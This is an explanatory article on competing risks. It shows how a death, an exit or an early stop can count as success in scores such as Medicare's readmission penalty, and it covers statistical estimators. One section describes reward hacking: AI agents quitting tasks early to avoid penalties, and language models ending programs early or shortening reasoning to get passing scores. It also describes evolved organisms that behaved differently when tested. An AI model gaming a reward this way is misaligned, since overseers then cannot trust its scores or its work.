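# Setting objectives when a death, an exit or an early stop can count as success

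## How a death or an exit can count as success

Many targets are met when a bad event does not happen within a set period. For example, a hospital may aim to avoid readmitting patients within 30 days, or a software agent may be expected to make no errors during a task. But a patient who dies can no longer be readmitted, and an agent that stops can no longer make errors, so the death or the stop counts as a success unless the designer of the score dealt with that possibility. Statisticians study this problem as competing risks. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards, it appears as a fault in how the reward treats the end of a task.

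Suppose a hospital aims for few readmissions within 30 days of discharge. Of 100 patients it discharges, 20 return in that time, 8 die at home without returning, and 72 do neither, so the readmission rate is 20%. If five of the 20 had died at home before they could return, the counts would be 15, 13 and 72, and the rate would be 15%. The readmission rate would be a quarter lower, even though five more people had died and nobody was better off.

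These proportions are roughly realistic. In *Safe homecoming intervention after hospital discharge*, a Swedish cohort study of people aged 75 or older, 19.3% of the 512 patients in the comparison group returned to hospital within 30 days and 8.4% died. Some of those deaths may have followed a readmission. Deaths can outnumber returns when the illness is deadlier. *Hierarchical models for semi-competing risks data* (Lee, Dominici and colleagues, 2015) examined 5,298 American patients with pancreatic cancer, of whom about 20% returned within 30 days of discharge and 23.7% died without returning.

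### The basic terms

Here, readmission is the *target event*, the event the objective is meant to prevent. In other settings, the target event may be one the objective is meant to produce, such as solving a task. A *terminal event* is one after which the target event can no longer happen or be seen. Death is a terminal event, and so are a person's departure from a programme and the end of an agent's run. In the mathematics of processes that move between states, the formal counterpart is an *absorbing state*, which a process cannot leave once it enters.

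A terminal event is also called a *competing event* when it is considered alongside the target event, because whichever comes first rules out the other or changes its meaning. Death rules out a later readmission to hospital, but a readmitted patient can still die. Events related in this one-way manner are usually called semi-competing risks, as Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock (2026) explain in *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*.

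*Censoring* means that observation stops before anyone knows the outcome. It is administrative when a study closes on a date fixed in advance, and informative when patients drop out because they are getting worse, since dropping out is then evidence about what would have happened next.

A patient's record stops at death, as it does when a patient leaves the study, but death does not always count as censoring. A patient who moves abroad on day ten may still enter a hospital there on day twenty, and the study will miss it. A patient who dies on day ten has no later admissions, so the study misses none. In *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) argue that the classification depends on the question. If the question is how many patients actually return to hospital, we know that those who died first did not. If it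 is how many would return if nobody died first, the answer for those patients is missing, and death counts as censoring. Young and colleagues are wary of this hypothetical because it is hard to imagine a study that could eliminate death.

### Three ways to mishandle the dead

A score can leave patients who die out of the denominator, count them as "no readmission", or treat them as if observation had simply stopped. In the 100-patient case, the five extra deaths improve the score under all three methods.

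| Treatment of patients who die at home | Original case | Five returns become deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them from the denominator | 20/92 = 21.7% | 15/87 = 17.2% |
| Keep them as "no readmission" | 20/100 = 20.0% | 15/100 = 15.0% |
| Treat them as if observation stopped | 1 − (90/100 × 72/82) = 21.0% | 1 − (90/100 × 72/77) = 15.8% |

The last row requires dates, so suppose that ten patients return in the first 15 days, all the deaths fall on day 15, and the remaining returns come later. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, the standard method for censored data, takes the share of patients still under observation who avoid readmission in each stretch and multiplies these shares together. In the original case, 90 of 100 avoid readmission in the first stretch, 8 then die, and 72 of the remaining 82 avoid it in the second. This gives the eight dead patients the same later risk as the 82 living ones,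 which adds about one imaginary readmission to the real 20.

All three treatments are in use. Dropping cases is common for deaths before discharge. *Is the Readmission Rate a Valid Quality Indicator?*, a 2014 review, holds that patients who die during their hospital stay have to be excluded from the denominator. This is sensible, since those patients could not be readmitted, but a hospital whose frailest patients die on the ward is then judged on a healthier group. *An econometric approach to aggregating multiple cardiovascular outcomes in German hospitals* gives an example of death coded as censoring. The third treatment counts death as the absence of a readmission. In *Measuring performance for end-of-life care*, Haneuse, Schrag and colleagues (2021) describe the usual analysis of readmission in American hospitals, which gives each patient a 1 for a readmission and a 0 otherwise, so a patient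 who dies before being readmitted gets a 0.

Treating death simply as the end of follow-up also distorts the estimated risk, sometimes badly. Sørensen and colleagues followed 156,245 Danish patients after a first blood clot in a vein and estimated how many would have a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death within ten years. The estimate was 30.7% when they treated deaths from other causes as censoring and 23.5% when they treated them as competing events. In a matched group from the general population, where fewer people died of other causes, the estimates were 23.2% and 20.2%. Censoring therefore more than doubled the apparent gap between the groups, from 3.3 to 7.5 percentage points.

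Recording "no readmission" for patients who died is slightly unusual among these cases because the record is accurate. Twenty patients in 100 did return, but it is a mistake to read the other 80 as successes. Young and colleagues point out that "no event" covers both people who survived without the event and people who died of something else. They give the extreme example of a prostate-cancer drug that causes instant death from heart disease in everyone who takes it. Nobody on the drug dies of prostate cancer, so it looks protective on that outcome.

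They also describe a real trial of high-dose oestrogen. Of 125 patients on the drug, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes. Of 127 on placebo, 35 died of prostate cancer and 54 of other causes, so there were 89 deaths in each arm. The confidence intervals are wide, and chance could explain the whole pattern, but it almost exactly matches the 100-patient case, with fewer deaths from the disease being treated, more from other causes, and about the same total.

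One simple defence is to count patients who either returned or died, which gives 28 in both versions of the hospital case. *External Exposome Factors and Adverse Heart Failure Outcomes in the OneFlorida+ Network* uses a combined count like this because patients who die are no longer at risk of readmission. With a combined count, a death in place of a return no longer improves the result, but it does not worsen it either.

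### When a death flatters the score

A death improves the score only if the patient would otherwise have come back. If one of the 72 patients who stayed well had died instead, the rate that includes the dead would remain at 20%, and the rate that excludes them would rise slightly to 22.0% (20/91). The flaw therefore matters more in practice when the same people are at risk of both events, as they often are.

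*Temporal trends and risk factors for readmission*, a study of stroke patients in Scotland, compared people aged 75 to 84 who went home with those who went to a care or nursing home. The care-home group had a much higher risk of death, concentrated in the first few months, and this held its readmission risk below that of the people who went home. Haneuse and colleagues found something similar among 17,685 Californian patients with pancreatic cancer, 35.2% of whom died within 90 days of discharge without returning. On the usual analysis, patients who went to a nursing or intermediate-care facility had odds of readmission 37% lower than patients who went home without care. Haneuse and colleagues then estimated the rate of readmission among patients who were still alive and had not yet returned. On that measure the two groups were level. What differed was the rate of death before any readmission,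 which was three and a half times as high in the facilities. (Odds and rates are different scales, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but an advantage that disappears altogether is hard to put down to the change of scale.)

The same thing happens to hospital ratings. Under the usual analysis, 69 of the 264 hospitals rated good on readmission and poor on mortality. When Haneuse and colleagues modelled death as a competing event, 77 hospitals lost a good readmission rating and 67 gained one. More than half of the hospitals therefore changed readmission rating, though some will have moved only slightly, because the line between good and poor was the rate expected for each hospital's mix of patients.

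### Flaw, exploitation and harm

None of this means that a Californian hospital let anyone die to improve its readmission rate. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, cuts payments to hospitals with too many readmissions for certain conditions, but pancreatic cancer is not one of them, so these hospitals had little to gain from a low rate. People often confuse three claims that need different evidence: that a score contains the flaw, that someone exploits it, and that harm results.

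Whether the flaw is present is a question about the score's rules, and one can settle it at a desk. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supply a formal version. Let J₁ be the expected total under the true objective and J₂ the expected total under the score that stands in for it. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

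J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For the hospital, let the score be minus the number of readmissions, and let the true objective subtract 1 for each readmission and 10 for each death. If five readmissions become deaths instead, the score rises from −20 to −15 and the true objective falls from −100 to −145. This meets the definition, which requires only that the two rank the outcomes differently, whether or not any hospital has noticed.

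The definition depends on which policies are available. If hospitals had no way to turn returns into deaths, they could not produce the reversal, and the pair might be safe for them. But Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a pair passes the test only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank every policy identically. Almost any practical score is therefore hackable in this sense, and the definition doesn't measure how large the reversal is or how easily someone could find it by accident.

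A score is exploited when it causes practice to shift towards the terminal event. Showing this requires evidence that practice changed and some reason to attribute the change to the score. Exploitation doesn't always cause harm, which means outcomes worse than they would have been without the score. A hospital might respond to a readmission target by arranging hospice care earlier for dying patients, many of whom would prefer it, and its score would improve with nobody worse off. Harm can also occur without exploitation, if a payer trusts the ratings and steers money or patients towards hospitals whose readmissions are low because more of their patients die.

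### Selection needs no intent

Exploitation can involve scheming, as it might with a hospital manager, but it doesn't have to. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean only a search that yields one candidate policy after another and tends to move towards higher scores. Such a search can find a high-scoring policy without any understanding of why it scores well.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* that bad practices can spread through human institutions without anyone intending it. In their model of competing laboratories, no researcher ever cheats, but methods vary. Laboratories that publish more have their methods copied more often and send out more students to found laboratories of their own. Sloppy methods produce publishable results faster, so they spread. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to the necks of giraffes, which grew longer over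 generations without any giraffe stretching. A readmission target could work in the same way if managers copied the practices of hospitals with low rates. Some of those practices might lower the rate by making it harder for very sick patients to come back, even if nobody knew which ones had that effect.

Computer programs evolved by selection are clearer examples because the question of motive doesn't arise. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of cases from researchers who witnessed them. In one, a system that uses evolution to repair faulty software had to fix a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved program returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. When another project limited processor use, the same system produced programs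 that slept forever.

In a third case, digital organisms passed a test by doing something close to dying. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The population evolved to stop copying whenever the test's inputs appeared, which let it pass, and went on copying faster outside the test.

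### An agent that stops at once

An AI agent can get its best score by doing nothing if its reward only penalises errors. Suppose an agent loses one point for each error and receives no other reward. Over a task of 50 steps, with an error on one step in ten, its expected score is −5. If it stops before the first step, it scores 0. A more skilled agent that makes an error on one step in a hundred has an expected score of −0.5, which is still lower than 0. Here the target event is an error and the terminal event is stopping, and any training procedure that favours higher totals will push the agent towards doing nothing.

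*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) uses the term *termination bias* for an agent's tendency to end a task as soon as possible to avoid further negative rewards. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small test tasks in which an agent can either continue until time runs out or end the episode early. In one task, every step loses a point, so the agent should quit at once. In the other, every step earns a point, so it should continue. Of three implementations of the same learning algorithm, one succeeded only at the task that rewards quitting, and the other two succeeded only at the task that rewards continuing. Testing an implementation only on the task it passed would have made a fixed tendency to quit or continue look like skill.

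Language models trained by reinforcement learning show related behaviour on much harder tasks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists reasoning with too few or overly short steps as a common way for models to exploit a flawed reward. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models doing coding tasks ended programs early and received passing scores without a correct solution.

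## Finding where deaths go in a score: Medicare's readmission penalty

You can check a score for this flaw by listing every way a case can end and working out what each ending adds to the score. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, Medicare's penalty for hospitals with too many readmissions, is a good place to try this because its rules are public and it costs hospitals hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

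*Mandated report* (2018), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the programme's history. In 2008 MedPAC recommended publishing hospitals' readmission rates and paying less to hospitals with high ones. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began publishing the rates in 2009. Congress created the penalty in 2010, and the first cuts came in October 2012, the start of fiscal 2013. The penalty initially covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and CMS later added chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, hip and knee replacement, and coronary bypass surgery. The maximum cut was 1% of a hospital's base Medicare inpatient payments in the first year, 2% in the second and 3% from fiscal 2015.

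The penalty affects most hospitals but is usually small. For fiscal 2018, MedPAC expected 81% of hospitals to have their payments reduced, with an average loss of $217,000. The total came to $556 million, or 0.3% of what Medicare paid hospitals.

### Every way a case can end

The calculation starts with an index stay, the hospital stay after which CMS checks for readmission. Gupta (2020), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, rebuilt the measure from Medicare claims, using code from the Yale team that ran it for CMS. An index stay must begin at least 30 days after any earlier discharge for the same condition, and the patient must leave the hospital alive. CMS looks for an unplanned admission to any hospital, for any reason, within 30 days of discharge. Multiple readmissions in that period count as one.

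These rules are enough to fill in a table of endings.

| How the case ends | In the denominator? | Counts as a readmission? |
|---|---|---|
| Death during the index stay | No | No |
| Departure against medical advice | No | No |
| Alive after 30 days, no return | Yes | No |
| Unplanned readmission, then recovery | Yes | Yes |
| Unplanned readmission, then death | Yes | Yes |
| Several unplanned readmissions | Yes | Yes, once |
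| Planned readmission only | Yes | No |
| Emergency or observation visit only | Yes | No |
| Death after discharge, no readmission | Yes | No |

The flaw is in the last row. Gupta's conditions for an index stay do not require the patient to survive the next 30 days, so patients who die at home in that time remain in the denominator and get the same 0 as patients who recovered.

In the first and last rows, a death also counts differently depending on where it happens. The earlier hospital had 20 readmissions among 100 discharges. If five more patients die on its wards, its rate stays at 20/100, or 20%. If it sends those patients home to die instead, its rate falls to 20/105, or 19%. The same people die either way, and the lower rate is no evidence of better care.

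The table also shows that a hospital can lower its rate without any patient dying, by keeping returning patients under observation, which Medicare doesn't treat as an admission. Congress asked MedPAC whether readmissions had fallen because hospitals were doing this. Observation stays grew slightly faster after the programme began, but by far too little to account for the fall, and they grew at similar rates among patients who had not recently been in hospital. Emergency visits after discharge rose about as much for conditions outside the programme as for those in it (2.1% against 1.9%). MedPAC therefore found little sign that hospitals had used this gap in the rules.

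### Risk adjustment

A hospital with sicker patients will have more readmissions, so CMS compares each hospital with what an average hospital would have achieved with the same patients. Jain, Peled and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Estimands and Estimates of Hospitalization Rates in Health Economics*, set out the model behind CMS's hospital-wide readmission measure. The penalty's measures for single conditions use the same kind of ratio. For patient *i* at hospital *j*, the model is

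ln(p / (1 − p)) = αⱼ + βZᵢ

where p is the probability of readmission, Zᵢ is the patient's risk factors, such as age and other illnesses, β is the weights on those factors, and αⱼ is a number for the hospital. CMS adds up the predicted probabilities using the hospital's own αⱼ, adds them up again using the average α across hospitals, and divides the first sum by the second. A ratio of 1.10 means 10% more readmissions than an average hospital would have had.

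This adjustment limits the effect of deaths but doesn't remove it. CMS fits the model to records in which patients who died before they could be readmitted are marked 0, the same as patients who stayed out of the hospital. If patients with very advanced heart disease often die before they can return, the model predicts fewer readmissions for such patients at every hospital, so a hospital gains nothing just by treating them. But if more of them die at one hospital than elsewhere, and some of those who died would otherwise have come back, that hospital's ratio falls.

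Jain and colleagues object instead that the ratio depends on how sick a hospital's patients are, even when its quality doesn't change. In their example, the better of two good hospitals gets the worse ratio (0.990 against 0.988) because its patient is sicker. The example is extreme, since it implies readmission probabilities above 85%, but a milder version occurs at realistic rates. A hospital whose α is 0.3 below average has a ratio of 0.76 if an average hospital would readmit 10% of the same patients, and 0.80 if an average hospital would readmit 30%. Jain and colleagues would rank hospitals by α, which would deal with this problem, but CMS would still be estimating α from records that give the dead a 0.

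### From the ratio to the penalty

Until fiscal 2018, CMS turned the ratios into a penalty with this formula, which Gupta gives in full:

penalty rate = (1/B) × Σₖ max(0, rₖ − 1) × bₖ, up to a maximum of 3%.

Here rₖ is the hospital's ratio for condition k, bₖ is what Medicare paid the hospital for index admissions with that condition over three years, and B is what Medicare paid it for all inpatient care over the same period. HHS, the US health department, says conditions with fewer than 25 eligible discharges don't count.

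Consider a hospital that receives $40 million a year from Medicare for inpatient care, so that B is $120 million.

| Condition | Payments over three years | Ratio | Payments for excess readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | $6 million | 1.10 | $600,000 |
| Pneumonia | $5 million | 1.04 | $200,000 |
| Heart attack | $4 million | 0.90 | $0 |

The last column adds up to $800,000. Dividing that by $120 million gives a penalty rate of 0.67%. CMS applies the rate to all the hospital's Medicare discharges in the penalty year, whatever the condition, so the hospital loses about $267,000. Its good result on heart attacks doesn't help, because the formula replaces any negative excess with zero.

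### What one readmission costs

The payments in the last column come to much more than the price of the extra readmissions. Suppose the hospital's $6 million for heart failure paid for 600 admissions at $10,000 each. Suppose also that an average hospital would have had 120 readmissions among those patients, or 20%, and this hospital had 132, which gives the ratio of 1.10. With one fewer readmission, the ratio would fall by 1/120 and the payments for excess readmissions would fall by $6 million/120, or $50,000, which is five times the price of an admission.

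The hospital saves this money over three years. Each year's penalty is based on three years of discharges, so a readmission affects three penalties in a row, by about $16,700 each.

In general, the penalty for one excess readmission equals the price of an admission divided by the expected readmission rate, so it is larger when readmissions are rarer. This is why MedPAC's report put the penalty for one excess readmission at almost five times the cost of the initial admission for heart failure, and more than 20 times for hips and knees. In 2013, MedPAC proposed that hospitals pay only what the excess readmissions cost. This would have cut the penalty per excess readmission by about 70% for heart failure and 95% for hips and knees, but Congress did not adopt the change.

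The arithmetic slightly overstates the effect of one readmission. CMS's model pulls each hospital's estimate towards the average, especially when the hospital has few patients, so one readmission moves the ratio by less than 1/120. A hospital well below a ratio of 1 also gains nothing under the penalty from preventing another readmission. But the hospital in the example saves as much money when a heart-failure patient dies at home instead of returning as when the patient stays well.

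### What a death costs

Medicare pays for survival through a separate scheme, Hospital Value-Based Purchasing. CMS withholds part of each participating hospital's payments and redistributes the money according to a mix of measures, including deaths within 30 days. Unlike the readmission penalty, this scheme can increase a high-scoring hospital's total payments.

Abdul-Aziz and colleagues reported in *Association Between Medicare Hospital Readmission Penalties and 30-Day Combined Excess Readmission and Mortality* (2017) that the incentive to prevent readmissions was more than ten times the incentive to prevent deaths. Michigan Medicine, the health system where several of them worked, explains that a hospital could lose up to 3% of the relevant payments for excess readmissions but could recoup only about 0.2% for low mortality. The study used data from fiscal 2014, when the maximum penalty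 was still 2%, so the ratio was about ten then. It rose to about 15 once the maximum reached 3%.

Both figures are the most a hospital could lose or gain, and Gupta notes that fewer than 5% of hospitals reached the cap in 2015. So the tenfold gap fairly describes how much money Medicare attached to each outcome, but it doesn't show how the payoff from preventing one more death compares with the payoff from preventing one more readmission.

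Abdul-Aziz and colleagues gave each of 1,963 hospitals a combined score, the average of its readmission ratio and a similar ratio for mortality. Penalties correlated strongly with readmissions (0.81) and weakly and negatively with mortality (−0.12), so hospitals where more patients died paid slightly smaller penalties, if anything. About 17% of hospitals had too many readmissions but did better than average on the combined score, and they lost 0.41% of their payments on average. Another 16% had few readmissions but a worse than average combined score, and they lost only 0.08%. Weighting the two ratios equally gives readmissions more weight than most people would, since most would count a death as far worse than a return to hospital.

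These numbers are more than ten years old, and the money at stake for mortality has grown since. Value-based purchasing at first changed a hospital's payments by at most about 1% in either direction. CMS now holds back 2%, according to its fact sheet *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). The scheme has five mortality measures, for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and bypass surgery. They share the 2% with measures of infections, patient satisfaction and spending, among others, while the separate penalty of up to 3% still depends only on readmissions. The "tenfold" figure is therefore out of date, but hospitals very probably still have more money at stake for readmissions than for deaths.

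### Counting days instead of readmissions

CMS already calculates an alternative, called excess days in acute care. It adds up the days each patient spends in an emergency department, under observation or in an unplanned readmission during the 30 days after discharge, and compares the total with the number expected for such patients. According to the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 2880*, which assesses the heart-failure version, the developers argue that separate measures encourage hospitals to relabel readmissions as observation stays, and that counting both as days removes the benefit of doing so. The measure also counts repeat readmissions and the length of each stay.

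The measure does not count deaths. A patient who dies at home on day ten spends no more days in acute care, so the death can lower the total. One remedy for any such count is to adjust for how many days each patient survived, so that this patient contributes only ten days in which a hospital visit could have happened.

Adjusting for days alive helps only a little. Suppose 100 patients all survive for 30 days and spend a total of 100 days in acute care, or 3.33 per 100 days alive. Now suppose one patient, who would have spent five days back in hospital later in the month, dies at home on day ten instead. The total falls to 95 days in acute care out of 2,980 days alive, or 3.19 per 100, so the score improves. Without the adjustment, it would be 95 out of 3,000, or 3.17. The adjustment therefore removes only about an eighth of the improvement caused by the death. It corrects for the lost time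 but doesn't count the death as a bad outcome. To do that, a measure would have to include death in the numerator. *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* examines this approach.

Switching to excess days would still change which hospitals are penalized. *Evaluation of Hospital Performance Using the Excess Days in Acute Care Measure* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) compared the two measures. The study covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia at 3,173 hospitals, according to *Recalculating Readmissions* (2020), an editorial about it. Physician's Weekly reported that more than a quarter of hospitals would have changed penalty status. Excess days also include observation stays, emergency visits and repeat readmissions, so this change is not evidence about how the measures handle deaths.

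For now, a hospital's excess days don't affect what Medicare pays it. The measures belong to a reporting programme in which hospitals lose money for failing to submit data, not for bad results. But CMS is expanding the measures, with a version for diabetes due in fiscal 2029.

### The rules in 2026

CMS changed the penalty formula after fiscal 2018. Hospitals with many poor patients tend to have more readmissions, so CMS now groups hospitals by the share of their Medicare patients who also qualify for Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. The regulation, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, replaces the 1 in the old formula with the median ratio in the hospital's group. It also multiplies the result by a "neutrality modifier", which keeps Medicare's total savings the same as under the old method.

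If the example hospital's medians were 1.03 for heart failure and 1.01 for pneumonia, its excesses would shrink to 0.07 and 0.03. Its penalty rate would fall from 0.67% to about 0.48%, before the modifier.

CMS's *Hospital Quality Program Updates in the FY 2026 Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2025) describes two more changes, which took effect in fiscal 2027, starting in October 2026. The readmission measures now include patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of Medicare's members. The measurement period is now two years instead of three, and for fiscal 2027 it runs from July 2023 to June 2025. CMS had also proposed including Medicare Advantage payments in the penalty calculation but dropped that part, so the formula still uses only traditional Medicare payments.

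As a side effect, this combination reduces what each extra readmission costs a hospital. Adding Medicare Advantage patients roughly doubles the number of patients in the measure, so one readmission moves the ratio about half as far, while the payments the ratio multiplies stay the same. By the earlier arithmetic, and ignoring the neutrality modifier, an extra heart-failure readmission would now cost about two and a half times the price of an admission instead of five times. A death that prevents a readmission likewise has less effect on the penalty, although the penalty for a given ratio doesn't change.

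CMS is also adding a seventh condition, sepsis, which is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals will receive confidential estimates of its effect on their penalties in fiscal 2028 and 2029, and it will affect payment from fiscal 2030. Sepsis patients are often frail and many die soon after they leave hospital, so how deaths are counted is likely to matter more for sepsis than for hip and knee replacements, where deaths within 30 days are rare.

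## Estimating an outcome that death can prevent

The standard measures of readmission are affected differently when patients die before they can return. An example with constant daily risks shows the differences clearly.

Under two hypothetical regimes for care after discharge, A and B, patients who are alive and have not yet been readmitted return to hospital at a rate of 0.8% a day. They die at a rate of 0.2% a day under regime A and 0.6% under regime B. Regime B is clearly worse, since it has triple the death rate and the same readmission rate, but it produces fewer readmissions over 30 days.

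### Hazard and cumulative incidence

A *hazard* is the rate at which an event happens among those who can still have it. When there are several kinds of event, each has its own *cause-specific hazard*. Let T be the time of a patient's first event, whether that is readmission or death. The cause-specific hazard of readmission is

α₁(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δt, and the event is readmission | T ≥ t) / Δt, as Δt shrinks to 0,

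and α₂(t) is the same for death. The hazard α₁ answers the question "How fast are patients returning now, among those who are alive and haven't returned yet?" In the example it is 0.008 a day under both regimes, while α₂ is 0.002 under A and 0.006 under B.

*Cumulative incidence* answers a different question: what share of everyone discharged has returned by day t, given that some die first? The formulas are

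S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [α₁(s) + α₂(s)] ds)

F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ α₁(s) S(s) ds.

S(t) is the share of patients who have had neither event by day t, and F₁(t) is the cumulative incidence of readmission. The second formula multiplies the hazard α₁ by S(s) because a patient must reach day s alive and out of hospital to be readmitted that day. Deaths reduce S(s), so they reduce F₁ even when α₁ stays the same.

With constant hazards the integral simplifies to

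F₁(t) = α₁/(α₁ + α₂) × (1 − e^(−(α₁ + α₂)t)).

Under regime A the two hazards add up to 0.010 a day, so 1 − e^(−0.30), or 25.9%, of patients are readmitted or die within 30 days. Readmission comes first in eight out of ten of these cases, so 20.7% of patients are readmitted and 5.2% die without being readmitted. Under regime B the hazards add up to 0.014 a day, and 34.3% of patients are readmitted or die. Readmission comes first in only eight out of 14 of these cases, so 19.6% of patients are readmitted and 14.7% die without being readmitted.

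Per 1,000 patients, regime B has 11 fewer readmissions than regime A and 95 more deaths before any readmission. It has fewer readmissions because the same readmission hazard applies to fewer people. By day 15, 861 of the 1,000 patients are still alive and out of hospital under A but only 811 under B, so about 6.9 patients a day are returning under A and 6.5 under B. Medicare records a 1 for a readmission and a 0 otherwise, which estimates cumulative incidence, so regime B scores better.

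### Why Kaplan-Meier overstates the risk

Real studies have to estimate these quantities from records, some of which end early because a patient moved away or the study closed. At each time u when something happens, let n be the number of patients still under observation with no event so far, d₁ the number who return and d₂ the number who die. Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025), in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, set out the two main estimators. If deaths count as censoring, one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate is

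1 − ∏ (1 − d₁/n),

with the product running over all times up to t. The Aalen-Johansen estimate of cumulative incidence is

∑ Ŝ(u−) × d₁/n,

where Ŝ(u−) is the estimated share of patients with neither event just before u. It comes from multiplying together 1 − (d₁ + d₂)/n over all earlier times.

In the earlier example of 100 discharged patients, Kaplan-Meier gave 21.0% because it applied the later readmission rate, 10/82, to the eight patients who had died as well as the 82 still alive. Aalen-Johansen applies that rate only to the living, so it gives 20.0%, the share who actually returned. Sørensen and colleagues found a much larger gap among their Danish patients with blood clots because almost half of them died of other causes.

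One minus Kaplan-Meier converges to 1 − e^(−0.008 × 30), or 21.3%, under both regimes A and B. The death hazard isn't in the formula, so tripling it doesn't change the estimate. The 21.3% would be correct if nobody died and the patients who would have died returned at the same rate as everyone else. It overestimates the share of patients who actually return by 0.6 percentage points under A and 1.7 under B.

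Longer periods make the error obvious. Over 200 days of regime B, one minus Kaplan-Meier gives 80% for readmission and, when readmission is censored instead of death, 70% for death without readmission. No patient can be in both groups, so the shares can't add up to 150%. The cumulative incidences are 54% and 40%.

### A hazard that keeps the dead in the denominator

Researchers usually want to compare groups while adjusting for age, illness and so on, and for that they use regression. The Cox model, the standard regression for hazards, estimates the ratio between two groups' cause-specific hazards when deaths count as censoring. But as regimes A and B show, two groups can have the same hazard of readmission and different cumulative incidences. In 1999 the statisticians Fine and Gray therefore proposed a model for a different rate, the *subdistribution hazard*, which depends only on the cumulative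 incidence:

λ(t) = −d/dt log(1 − F₁(t)).

It answers the question "How fast are patients returning, among everyone who has not yet returned, dead or alive?" Dead patients stay in the denominator and can never have the event. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause-specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, say this has puzzled people ever since the model appeared. They connect it to the ordinary hazard with a *reduction factor*:

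λ(t) = r(t) × α₁(t), where r(t) = S(t)/(1 − F₁(t)).

The factor r(t) is the proportion of not-yet-readmitted patients who are still alive. It starts at 1 and falls as deaths accumulate. By day 30 it is 0.935 under regime A and 0.817 under regime B, so the subdistribution hazards have fallen from 0.008 to about 0.0075 and 0.0065, respectively. Over the 30 days, the ratio of B's hazard to A's is about 0.94. A Fine-Gray analysis would therefore show a 6% reduction in readmission under regime B, all of it due to deaths.

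| 30-day result | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-specific hazard of readmission, per day | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Subdistribution hazard of readmission on day 30 | 0.0075 | 0.0065 |
| One minus Kaplan-Meier for readmission | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Cumulative incidence of readmission | 20.7% | 19.6% |
| Cumulative incidence of death before readmission | 5.2% | 14.7% |
| Neither event | 74.1% | 65.7% |

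Looking only at the cumulative incidence of readmission, or at the subdistribution hazard, makes the regime with more deaths look better. Looking only at Kaplan-Meier or the cause-specific hazard of readmission shows no difference between the regimes. All of these numbers are calculated correctly, but the difference in deaths appears only in the row on deaths.

### What the records cannot show

The number of patients who would have returned if nobody had died depends on whether those who died would have been more or less likely to return than the others. Records of first events can't show which, however many there are.

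*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) considers an animal exposed to several causes of death. Tsiatis assumes that each cause has its own potential survival time, the age at which it would kill the animal if it were the only risk. Researchers see only the earliest of these times and its cause. Tsiatis proved that a model with independent potential times can exactly reproduce any pattern of such records. The model uses each cause-specific hazard from the records as the hazard of a separate, independent time. Infinitely many models with dependent times fit equally well, so the fit of a model that assumes independence is no evidence that the risks are independent.

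The mistake can be large. Tsiatis's example has two causes of death, with

P(Y₁ > t₁, Y₂ > t₂) = exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − δt₁t₂),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the potential survival times and δ controls how they depend on each other. If the second cause disappeared, e^(−1), or 37% of animals, would live past age 10. With δ at 0.02, someone who assumed independence and made no other error would calculate 14%.

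Under regime B, between 19.6% and 34.3% of patients would return within 30 days if nobody died. The lower limit assumes that none of the patients who died would have returned, and the upper limit assumes that all of them would have. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of 21.3% lies between these limits, and all three figures are consistent with the records. For regime A, the range is 20.7% to 25.9%. The ranges overlap, so the records don't show which regime would have more readmissions if nobody died. Peterson derived limits of this kind, as Bedford and Meilijson note in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, a paper on machines that can fail in two ways.

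*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds once data on patients' characteristics are included. But these conditions apply within particular families of models, so they replace an assumption about independence with assumptions about the form of the model.

Sørensen and colleagues list independence between the risks as an assumption of the cause-specific model, but Beyersmann and colleagues argue convincingly that estimating the cause-specific hazard doesn't require it. The hazard on day 20 concerns only patients who are alive and haven't returned by day 20. Everyone in this group is already known to be alive, so removing the dead from the count adds no information that could change the rate. The assumption matters only when someone uses the hazard to describe what would happen if nobody died.

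### When patients die after readmission

So far the analysis has stopped at each patient's first event, but readmitted patients can still die. Suppose that under regime A they die at a rate of 1% a day. By day 30, 8.1% of all patients will have died, compared with 12.5% if the rate is 3% a day. In both cases, an analysis of first events gives 20.7% readmitted and 5.2% dead.

Models for semi-competing risks, also known as illness-death models, add the missing step. Daggy, Perkins and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Rural Versus Urban Residence on Risk of Unplanned Readmission*, used one with three hazards for each patient:

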